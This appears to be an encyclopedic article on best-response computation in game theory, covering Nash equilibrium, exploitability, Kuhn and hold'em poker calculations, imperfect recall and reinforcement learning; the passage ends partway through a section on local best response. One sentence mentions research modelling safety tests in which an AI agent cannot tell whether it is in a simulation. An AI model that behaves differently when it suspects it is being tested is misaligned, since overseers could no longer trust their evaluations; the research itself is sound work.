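# Best-response computation in game theory and its relation to optimising agents

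## Games, best responses and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on the choices of others, who may be people, firms or machines. A best response is a choice that gives one participant the best result when everyone else's choices are fixed. Much of the field is based on this idea. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome, every participant plays a best response to the others. The idea also applies to a machine learning system trained to maximise a reward in an environment with other agents, because training searches for the behaviour that scores highest against them.

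The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who makes the same offer to two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each entry in the table gives suspect 1's payoff, then suspect 2's; higher is better.

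| | Suspect 2 stays silent | Suspect 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays silent** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Suspect 1 confesses** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

We can find suspect 1's best responses one column at a time. If suspect 2 stays silent, suspect 1 gets 1 for silence and 10 for confessing. If suspect 2 confesses, suspect 1 gets −10 for silence and −1 for confessing. Confessing is the best response in both columns, and by symmetry the same is true for suspect 2. So both confess and get −1 each, although each would have got 1 if both had stayed silent. Neither suspect needs to predict the other's choice, or even know the other's payoffs, to see that confessing is best.

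The mathematician John Nash used these payoffs, without a story, in one of six small examples in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). Any four payoffs produce the dilemma if the lone confessor does best, followed by the silent pair, the confessing pair and the lone silent suspect.

### Strategies and payoffs

Each player in a game has a set of actions to choose from. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. It need not be an amount of money. Most people would take a sure 999,999 dollars over an even chance of two million, and their payoffs should reflect that. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change that player's best responses.

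A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation it can face. Machine learning researchers call this a policy. A pure strategy involves no randomness, so in a game with a single move it is just an action. With a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, for example confessing with probability 0.3.

Once players randomise, what counts is the expected payoff, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Write s for a full list of strategies, one per player, and sⱼ(aⱼ) for the probability that player j takes action aⱼ. Then player i's expected payoff is

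uᵢ(s) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · s₁(a₁) · s₂(a₂) · … · sₙ(aₙ),

where the sum runs over every combination of actions a. Suppose suspect 2 confesses with probability q. Silence then earns suspect 1 an expected 1 − 11q, and confessing earns 10 − 11q. Confessing is ahead by 9 whatever q is.

### Best responses

Let s₋ᵢ stand for the strategies of everyone except player i. The best responses of player i are

BR(s₋ᵢ) = argmax over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

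that is, the set of strategies at which the expected payoff reaches its maximum. It is a set because several strategies may tie for first place. With s₋ᵢ fixed, player i faces a problem with only one decision-maker in it, which is why Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, could hand the search for a best response to ordinary reinforcement learning.

In a game with finitely many players and actions, at least one best response is always pure. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions it mixes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Since there are finitely many actions, one of them has the highest payoff, and playing it does at least as well as any mixture. With infinitely many actions, a player may have no best response. For example, if a player can name any real number below 5 and receives that number as its payoff,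 a slightly larger number is always available.

A mixed strategy's payoff is an average over its actions, so moving probability from one action to another that earns more raises the average. A mixed best response therefore uses only actions that tie for the highest payoff, and the player is indifferent among them. Any other mixture of those actions is also a best response, so a player has either one best response, which is pure, or infinitely many.

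Matching pennies illustrates this indifference. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If player 2 shows heads with probability q, heads earns player 1 an expected 2q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q. At q = 0.6 these are 0.2 and −0.2, so the only best response is to play heads every time. The two are equal only at q = 0.5, where every strategy earns player 1 zero. Player 1 then gains nothing by also playing heads half the time, but has a reason to do so because player 2 could exploit any other mixture. Each player's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on the other player's payoffs.

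### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so sᵢ is in BR(s₋ᵢ) for every i. No player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual confession is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because one of the two players would always gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

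Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves this using best responses. The proof takes a list of strategies, one for each player, and maps it to the set of all lists that "counter" it, meaning that each player's new strategy is a best response to the others' old ones. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of this map. Kakutani's theorem (1941) guarantees a fixed point if the map meets two conditions. First, the set of lists that counter any given list must be convex, which holds because any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Second, if a sequence of lists and a sequence of lists countering them both converge, the limit of the second sequence must counter the limit of the first. This holds because payoffs change continuously with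 the probabilities in the mixed strategies.

A year later Nash replaced the set-valued map with an ordinary function, which makes the argument easier to follow by hand. For each action a of player i, let gᵢ(a) be what the player would gain by switching to a, or zero if it would gain nothing. Then shift probability towards the actions with gains:

new sᵢ(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads. Player 2 loses 1 and would win 1 with tails, a gain of 2, so the formula raises its probability of tails from 0 to 2/3. Because the formula changes this pair of strategies, the pair is not an equilibrium. The function is continuous, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of strategies unchanged. At that list, no player can gain by switching actions. Each player uses at least one action that earns no more than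 the player's current average, so that action's g is zero. If any of the player's other actions had a positive g, the formula would lower the probability of the action with zero g, changing the list. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no practical way to find one, which can be very hard.

The definition also does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In another of Nash's examples, two players get 1 each if their choices match and −10 each if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the first option or for both to choose the second. If one player aims for the first equilibrium and the other for the second, each plays an equilibrium strategy but both lose 10. The definition allows a third equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin and has an expected payoff of −4.5.

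An equilibrium also doesn't have to be good for anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium leaves both suspects worse off than if both had stayed silent. Another example, in Nash's paper, gives both players a payoff of 1 if both pick the first option and nothing otherwise. Both picking the second option is still an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. Neither would lose by switching either, and Nash gave this equilibrium as an example of instability.

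Whether people actually play equilibria is a separate question, and researchers have doubted it since the concept was introduced. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the players did not confess every time, and that Flood and Dresher saw this as evidence against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds make a different game, so the result did not show that confessing would be irrational in a single round. His reply is sound, but it defends the equilibrium only as an account of what is rational, not as a prediction of what people will do.

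### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Matching pennies is one. Here most of the looseness disappears, thanks to a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928:

max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = v.

On the left side, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 chooses the reply that is worst for player 1. On the right side, player 2 commits first. The game value v is the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever the opponent does; player 2 can guarantee −v. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) explains that von Neumann needed mixed strategies to get this result. With pure strategies, whoever commits first in matching pennies loses, so the left side is −1 and the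 right side is 1. With mixed strategies, both sides are 0, because a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin can announce this in advance without lowering their expected payoff, as long as the result of the toss stays secret.

In two-player zero-sum games, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy guarantees its player the game value. All equilibria therefore give a player the same payoff, and neither player is worse off if they choose their strategies from different equilibria. Equilibria are also much easier to find in these games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that computing one takes polynomial time, whereas the problem is PPAD-hard in other games, which suggests that a fast general method for them is unlikely.

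### How far a strategy is from equilibrium

Best responses also give a way to measure how far a list of strategies is from equilibrium. Work out what each player would gain by switching to a best response, and add up the gains:

NashConv(s) = Σᵢ [ max over sᵢ′ of uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s) ].

Every term in NashConv is zero or more, and the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the current payoffs u₁(s) and u₂(s) cancel, as *RSD-Poker* (2026) notes, so NashConv is the sum of what the two best responses earn. Calculating it therefore doesn't require knowing the game value.

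Exploitability can also describe one strategy alone in a zero-sum game. It is then the distance between the game value and the strategy's worst-case payoff:

exploitability(s₁) = v − min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂).

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, has a game value of 0. Its equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time. Suppose player 1 always plays rock and player 2 plays this uniform mixture. Player 1 cannot improve, because every action has an expected payoff of 0 against uniform play. Player 2 could gain 1 by switching to paper. The players' possible gains sum to a NashConv of 1 and average to an exploitability of 0.5. When exploitability is measured for each strategy separately, it is 1 for always playing rock and 0 for uniform play.

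In that match player 2 is perfectly safe, and it wins nothing. It plays an equilibrium strategy against about the weakest opponent there is, and on average it ties. Kjeldsen reports the old complaint that von Neumann's solution is too defensive, and this is what the complaint amounts to. Leaning towards paper earns more but opens the player to attack:

| Strategy | Payoff against "always rock" | Worst-case payoff | Exploitability |
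|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time paper, otherwise uniform | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always paper | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses every round if the opponent plays scissors instead. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of programs that adapt to their opponents, treats the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable as central, because a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable. How a player should balance the two depends on how much it knows about its opponent and whether that opponent can change strategy.

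These measures need more care when there are three or more players. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) compares NashConv with the largest single gain and finds that NashConv can stay the same while one player's gain doubles. For example, if three players' possible gains change from 1, 1 and 0 to 2, 0 and 0, the sum is still 2, but the first player's incentive to deviate has doubled. The largest gain reflects that change, but it is 2 whether one player could gain 2 or all three could. The names of these measures also vary between papers. *Projected Exploitability Descent* uses "exploitability" for the largest gain, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

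### Sequential games and hidden information

Most games of interest have many moves, and in many of them players cannot see everything. In poker, the full history of a hand includes every private card, but a player knows only its own cards and the public betting. An information state is everything a player has observed when it must choose, and it is usually consistent with several possible histories. As Timbers and colleagues define it for poker, one information state groups all the histories that differ only in the opponent's private cards. In chess or Go nothing is hidden, so each information state corresponds to a single history. A strategy assigns action probabilities to information states. This applies to a best response too, so its choices cannot depend on the opponent's private cards. Von Neumann treated a strategy in such games as a complete plan, made before play begins, for every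 situation that could arise. Each plan then becomes one row or column of a very large table, and all the results above still hold. The difficulty is the table's size, since a player with 20 information states and two actions in each has 2²⁰ pure strategies, more than a million.

Nash solved a small three-player card game by hand. Each player holds one card, high or low, and they take turns to bet or pass. In the game's only equilibrium, the first player slow-plays, betting on a high card only about 31 per cent of the time, and the third player bluffs, betting on a low card about 64 per cent of the time after two passes. On average, the third player gains and the other two lose. Nash expected that much more complex games might be solvable only by approximate computation.

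## Calculating an exact best response

Given a payoff table and the opponent's probabilities, finding a best response takes only arithmetic. The player multiplies each column by the probability that the opponent plays it, adds up each row, and picks the row with the highest total. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Rock then earns −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors earns −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so paper is the best response.

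Calculating a best response from a table with m rows and n columns takes mn multiplications, about as many additions and m − 1 comparisons, which is roughly the work of reading the table once. With more players the arithmetic stays simple, but the table grows exponentially. A game with thirty players and two actions each has a table of more than a billion cells. In a game with many moves, the table can become too large even with two players.

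### Working backwards through a game

For sequential games there is a procedure that never builds the table. It works on the game tree, which branches at every move and every chance event. Fix the opponent's policy, and the opponent's moves become random events with known probabilities, just like the deal of the cards. For each history h, let w(h) be the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and opponent actions in it. By Bayes' rule, a player at information state I should believe that the true history is h with probability

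P(h | I) = w(h) / Σ w(h′),

where the sum runs over all the histories h′ in I. The player's own earlier actions do not appear in w. Every history in I contains the same ones, so they would cancel.

The algorithm then chooses actions, starting with the last decisions in the game. At each information state, it computes each action's average payoff over the possible histories, weighted by the probabilities above, and keeps the action with the highest average. It then moves back to the preceding decisions, holding the later choices fixed. When it reaches the root of the tree, it has a best response and that response's expected payoff.

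*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of the calculation that skips the division in Bayes' rule. The denominator is the same for every action at an information state, so dividing by it cannot change which action has the highest value. The program passes the weights forward through the tree and the values back.

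A single backward pass is enough to compute an exact best response because the opponent never reacts. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) applies this to programs that look only a limited number of moves ahead. If the opponent's policy is fixed both before and after that limit, one backward pass replaces the repeated passes of an equilibrium algorithm. Researchers still use the full calculation to evaluate trained agents. *NashDreamer* (2026), for example, trains agents on a learned model of a game but computes best responses to them on the real game's tree, using the true probability of every chance event. Simultaneous moves can be handled the same way by having one player move first in the tree and leaving that move out of the other player's information state.

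### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, J, Q and K. Both players ante 1 and receive one card each. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets 1. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call. The higher card wins a showdown.

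Suppose the second player calls a bet only with K, and bets after a check only with K. What is the first player's best response?

The last decision comes when the first player has checked and the second player has bet. If the first player holds Q, the other card was equally likely to be J or K before the bet. This opponent never bets with J, so by Bayes' rule the probability of K is now 1. Calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so the first player should fold. A first player with J should fold for the same reason. A first player with K never faces a bet from this opponent, so its choice does not matter.

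With that settled, the opening decision is a matter of averaging over the two cards the opponent may hold:

| First player's card | Bet | Check, and fold to a bet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ½(1) + ½(−2) = −0.5 | ½(−1) + ½(−1) = −1 | Bet |
| Q | ½(1) + ½(−2) = −0.5 | ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0 | Check |
| K | 1 | 1 | Either |

The first player bluffs with its worst card because the second player will fold Q. The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns (−0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 per hand on average. The game value is −1/18 for the first player, so the second player could have guaranteed itself an average gain of 1/18. It loses 1/6 against this best response, so its exploitability is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9.

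The second player corrects both kinds of caution in their only equilibrium strategy by also betting J a third of the time after a check and calling with Q a third of the time. When the first player holds Q and faces a bet, J has weight ½ × ⅓ and K has weight ½, so their probabilities are ¼ and ¾. Calling earns ¼(2) + ¾(−2) = −1, the same as folding. Carrying the calculation through to the root gives −1/18, so the best response gains nothing over the game value.

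A best response must make the same choice in every true state of the game that belongs to one information state, even though the program calculating it has access to all the cards. If the program instead picked the best action in each true state, a first player with J facing the cautious opponent would bet when the opponent has Q and check when the opponent has K, for an average of 0 instead of −0.5. The total would come to 1/3, twice the correct figure, but no player could follow that policy because the two cases form one information state. Timbers and colleagues built their search program around this restriction. It samples the opponent's hidden cards from the probabilities given by Bayes' rule instead of searching from the real cards.

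Using the tree saves work even in this tiny game. Each player has six information states with two actions apiece, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies per player and a payoff table with 4,096 cells. The tree has 30 endings, five for each of the six possible deals. Robert Wilson's 1972 paper *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* makes such savings by generating strategies from the players' decision trees only when an equilibrium algorithm needs them.

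### Scaling up to limit hold'em

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five public cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting with fixed bet sizes. Johanson and colleagues put the number of game states at about 9 × 10¹⁷. A machine that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years to examine them all once. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) later gave about a third as many game states, and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information states.

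The 2011 program got the time down to about a day, without any approximation, through four changes:

- **It walks a smaller tree.** Each node of this "public tree" is what a spectator who sees no private cards would see. A player may hold any of 1,326 two-card hands at such a node, but the opponent cannot tell which, so its action probabilities are the same for all of them. The program looks them up once and reuses them. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
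- **It sorts hands at the showdown.** Comparing every possible hand with every possible opposing hand takes over a million comparisons. With the hands in order of strength, the program moves up the list and keeps running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. It then corrects for pairs of hands that share a card. This step runs 7.7 times faster than the direct comparison.
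- **It merges equivalent suits.** A pair of twos is worth the same in any suits until further cards make the suits matter. Merging such cases makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the strategy under test treats them alike.
- **It splits the work.** After the first round of betting the game breaks into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve. Each takes about four and a half minutes, or 76 days in all on one processor. With 72 processors the job takes just over a day.

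Researchers could now measure the worst-case performance of serious poker programs for the first time, having previously ranked them by tournament results. The table gives figures for five programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program in the competition.

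| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

A program that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750, and by a professional's rule of thumb a strong player should win at least 50. Even the least exploitable of these programs, at 135, could lose more than two and a half times that target. The tournament results barely reflected exploitability. Hyperborean and PULPO did about equally well against Rockhopper, although PULPO was three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO even won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings, because it gave up safety to take more from weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues thought a real opponent was unlikely to win as much as these exploitability figures, because the best response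 is calculated from the program's complete strategy, which an opponent would not have.

The results were also a test of how people built these programs. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so designers merged similar hands to make a smaller "abstract" game, found a near-equilibrium of that, and played it in the real game. Earlier work on a toy game had shown that a finer abstraction could produce a more exploitable strategy. In limit hold'em this rarely seemed to happen, and larger abstractions brought steady but diminishing improvements. But running the equilibrium algorithm for longer on the same abstraction could make the strategy more exploitable in the real game. Its exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, while in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a system keeps improving on its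 training data while getting worse on other data.

Designers had computed some strategies with deliberately wrong payoffs to make them more aggressive. Surprisingly, one of these, trained as if every win paid 7 per cent extra, was less exploitable in the real game than the strategy trained with the correct payoffs on an abstraction of the same size. Their exploitabilities were 227 and 235. Johanson and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that the wrong payoffs may have masked some of the errors from merging hands.

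Once designers could measure a program's worst-case loss, they could work to reduce it. In 2015 the same research group at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a limit hold'em program with an exploitability of just under 1 on this scale.

The calculation is now routine for smaller games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released code that computes exact exploitability for five games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds each. One is a version of Hex on a three-by-three board with 29 billion states and 27 million information states. Players cannot see each other's pieces and lose a turn if they try an occupied cell. Few people had written such code before, because it is hard to make efficient, and most studies had relied on much smaller games or on head-to-head matches.

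### Games that are too large

No-limit hold'em uses the same cards as limit hold'em, but players may bet almost any whole number of dollars up to everything they have. Johanson measured the size of the version that the annual competition had used since 2010, where each player starts with $20,000. It has about 10¹⁵¹ betting sequences that end in a decision, compared with 6,378 in limit hold'em. Together with the cards, that makes 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information states, around 10¹⁴⁷ times as many as in the limit game. Neither a hundredfold speed-up nor better hardware makes a difference on that scale. Designers can shrink the game by treating similar bets, such as $99 and $101, as the same, but then an exact calculation on the smaller game covers only opponents who keep to its bet sizes.

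Go has no hidden information, so calculating a best response doesn't require the Bayes' rule step. The game tree is still too large to search, with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points by the estimate that Timbers and colleagues cite. They add that knowing the exact exploitability would be of little use anyway. A strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. In games of this size, researchers train an approximate best response instead. When opponents can be arbitrary programs, some have no computable best response.

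### Players that forget

The backward calculation also needs perfect recall, which means the player remembers everything it has observed and done. Formally, any two histories in the same information state must contain the same sequence of the player's own information states and actions. This is why the player's earlier actions cancelled in Bayes' rule. If those actions differ between histories, the player's correct beliefs depend on its earlier choices, which the calculation has not reached yet.

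Suppose a player draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black, looks at it, and either stops or goes on. If the player goes on, it forgets the colour and must choose X or Y.

| Card | Stop | Go on, then X | Go on, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Black | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Working backwards, we start with the choice between X and Y, but which is better depends on which cards the player goes on with. If we assume both colours are equally likely at that point, X averages 2 and Y averages 1.5, so we pick X. The player should then go on with red and stop with black, which averages 2.5. Yet choosing Y, stopping with red and going on with black averages 3. Checking the first plan one decision at a time does not reveal the mistake, because each choice in it is best given the others. To reach the better plan, the player has to change all three choices together.

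Here we can try both X and Y and work out the rest each time. With k forgetful decisions of this kind there are 2ᵏ combinations to try, and a general shortcut is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". We can turn any such problem into a game. Chance picks one condition at random, and the player must give a value for each of its three variables in turn. At each step the player sees only the variable's name and has forgotten everything before it. The player wins if its answers satisfy the condition.

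Since the player's answer can depend only on the variable's name, a pure strategy assigns true or false to every variable. The player can win every time exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Finding best responses in such games is therefore NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for doing so would also efficiently solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP. A player with perfect recall would have no difficulty, because it would remember its earlier answers and need to satisfy only one condition at a time.

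Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, the time needed to find a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. They also proved that with imperfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem remains NP-hard with one player and a tree only three moves deep.

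Forgetting can be worse still if a player does not know whether it has faced the current decision before. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example in which a player faces the same choice, continue or exit, up to three times. Exiting at the third earns 10, continuing all three times earns 1, and exiting earlier earns nothing. The two pure strategies, always continuing and always exiting, earn 1 and 0, but continuing with probability 20/27 each time earns about 1.83 on average. So the rule that some best response is pure does not hold here if the player must randomise afresh at each decision.

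Cases like these arise in practice. A team whose members cannot communicate is equivalent to one forgetful player, and poker programs often discard old information to save memory. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also model safety tests in which an AI agent must not be able to tell, or remember, whether it is acting in a simulation. On their 61 test problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer solved only tiny cases. Faster algorithms found policies that no single change of action would improve, but which may not be the best overall. The plan worth 2.5 in the card game is one such policy.

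Under A-loss recall, a player may forget what it did but not what it learned from chance, and this kind of forgetting does not harm the calculation. Suppose a player presses one of two buttons, forgets which, and must then press another. If it follows a pure strategy, it can work out the first button from the strategy. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) shows that a pure best response computed as if the player forgot nothing is still a best response when it does forget. The backward calculation therefore works again and takes polynomial time. The card game falls outside this class because the player forgets the colour, which chance decided.

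A-loss recall makes best responses tractable, but *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) shows that finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff stays NP-hard, and that an equilibrium may not exist if players must randomise separately at each decision. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends the tractable class to one-player games that can be turned into A-loss games by reordering the player's actions. It also shows how to rewrite any game as an A-loss game, provided that players always know whether they have faced a decision before, but the rewritten game can be exponentially larger.

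## Learning a best response by reinforcement learning

When a game tree is too large to search, a program can use reinforcement learning to look for a best response by trial and error. It plays many games against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, records the payoffs that follow its choices, and shifts towards the choices with higher payoffs. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning works from play alone, without the full tree or the opponent's probabilities.

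### From a game to a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning algorithms solve Markov decision processes. In such a process a single agent picks an action in each state, and the action leads, with fixed probabilities, to a reward and a next state. A game becomes a process of this kind in four steps:

1. Fix the policies of all the other players.
2. Take the player's information states as the states. With perfect recall, an information state includes everything the player has seen and done, so earlier events add nothing to it.
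3. For each action a at information state I, work out the probability that the player's next decision comes at I′. This is P(I′ | I, a) = Σ P(h | I) · P(I′ | h, a), summed over the histories h in I. The first factor comes from Bayes' rule, as in the backward calculation. The second is the probability that chance events and the other players' moves lead from h to I′.
4. Take the game's payoffs as the rewards.

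Let V(I) be the most that the player can expect to earn from I onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(I) = max over a of [ r(I, a) + Σ P(I′ | I, a) · V(I′) ],

where r(I, a) is the expected reward before the player's next decision and the sum runs over all possible next information states I′. A policy that always picks an action reaching this maximum is optimal in the process. It is also a best response in the game, because any policy's expected total reward equals its expected payoff against the fixed policies.

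Against the cautious opponent in Kuhn poker, who bets or calls only with K, this equation gives the same values as the backward calculation, such as 0 for checking with Q and −0.5 for betting. But a learner could also reach them by playing and averaging, without using Bayes' rule or knowing how the opponent plays. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate q(I, a) for each action and adjusts it after every move:

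new q(I, a) = q(I, a) + α · [ r + max over a′ of q(I′, a′) − q(I, a) ],

where r is the reward just received and α is a small step size. The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. In a large game, a neural network has to replace the table of estimates, and the guarantee is lost.

The state could also include everything in the game, even the opponent's cards. The player cannot see all of it, so the problem becomes a partially observed Markov decision process. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes a game in which only one of the two players sees the full state. That player finds a best response by solving an ordinary Markov decision process, while the other has to solve a partially observed one.

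The other players may act at random, react to what they see or change their behaviour, as long as they do so by a fixed rule. In *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024), the opponent switches among several policies at random, with probabilities that depend on its current policy. In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025), the opponents remember only the last few steps and draw a hidden strategy before the match. Both cases reduce to partially observed processes whose state includes the opponent's hidden policy or strategy, although solving them exactly can be intractable.

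Ordinary single-agent training therefore pushes an agent toward a best response to its environment, including any people or programs in it. The agent can't tell from its rewards alone which effects come from the rules of the game and which come from the other players' habits. *NashDreamer* demonstrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the payoffs whenever someone plays paper. A model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. A model given only one player's actions had a larger error after training than before, because the same action kept leading to different results.

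The reduction guarantees a best response only under three assumptions. The other players must keep their policies fixed, because a best response to one policy can lose badly to another. Training must reach the optimum, or the result is only an approximate best response. The reward must also match the player's actual payoff, or training finds a best response in a different game.

### When the other players learn too

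The simplest way to train several agents is to let each one learn on its own and treat the rest as part of its environment. The first assumption fails for these agents, called independent learners, because each agent's environment changes whenever another agent updates its policy. In matching pennies, if player 2 shows heads too often, player 1 learns to show heads. Player 2 then learns to show tails, player 1 follows, and the cycle starts again.

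Rudolph and colleagues note that this kind of training can produce policies that are as exploitable as possible. A learner that can only represent pure strategies can't play rock-paper-scissors well, and one that can mix may still cycle. However, in more than 7,000 training runs, well-tuned general-purpose methods did at least as well as algorithms designed for games with hidden information. The general-purpose methods limited the size of each update and rewarded randomness in the policy, and good settings used more randomness than is usual in single-agent problems.

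Without such care, training may not improve the worst case at all. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a common reinforcement learning method, with default settings to train an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who picks legal actions at random.

Agents can also overfit to their training partners. To measure this, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired each agent with partners from the other runs. If D is the average total reward of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

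(D − O) / D.

They called this effect joint-policy correlation. Their main test was laser tag on a grid, where an agent scores a point for hitting another twice with a beam of light. On a small map where agents could see almost everything, the two agents' combined score fell from 30.44 with the original partner to 20.03 with a new one, a loss of 34.2 per cent. On a larger map, where they could see less, the loss was 71.7 per cent. The new partners had learned the same game by the same method, so the agents had adapted to the habits of one particular partner.

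The loss nearly disappeared in two other games, at 0.3 per cent when agents collected apples and 2.2 per cent when both scored if both reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these tasks need no coordination. The laser tag figures add up both agents' points, so they show that unfamiliar agents tagged each other less often, not that one agent could exploit the other.

Training against a mixture of policies, using a parallel version of a method called PSRO, cut the losses on these two maps to 5.5 and 15 per cent. The agents scored slightly less with their own partners (28.20 instead of 30.44 on the small map) but much more with new ones. The method still relies on the first assumption, because each agent learns a response to the policies in the mixture, but a broader mixture makes an agent less likely to meet behaviour it has not trained against.

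### Local best response in poker

Researchers can freeze a finished agent's policy to test it, so the first assumption holds. Finding a strong response in a very large game is still difficult. In no-limit hold'em, a simple method called local best response does this without any training. Lisý and Bowling (2016) describe it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

The program tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 hands that the opponent could hold. After every move by the opponent, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the opponent's own policy. It then looks one action ahead. It assumes that the opponent may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand. The value of raising by b, compared with folding, is

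f · pot + (1 − f) · [ w · (pot + b) − (1 − w) · (c + b) ],

where f is the probability that the opponent folds, w is the probability of winning if it does not, and c is the amount needed to call.

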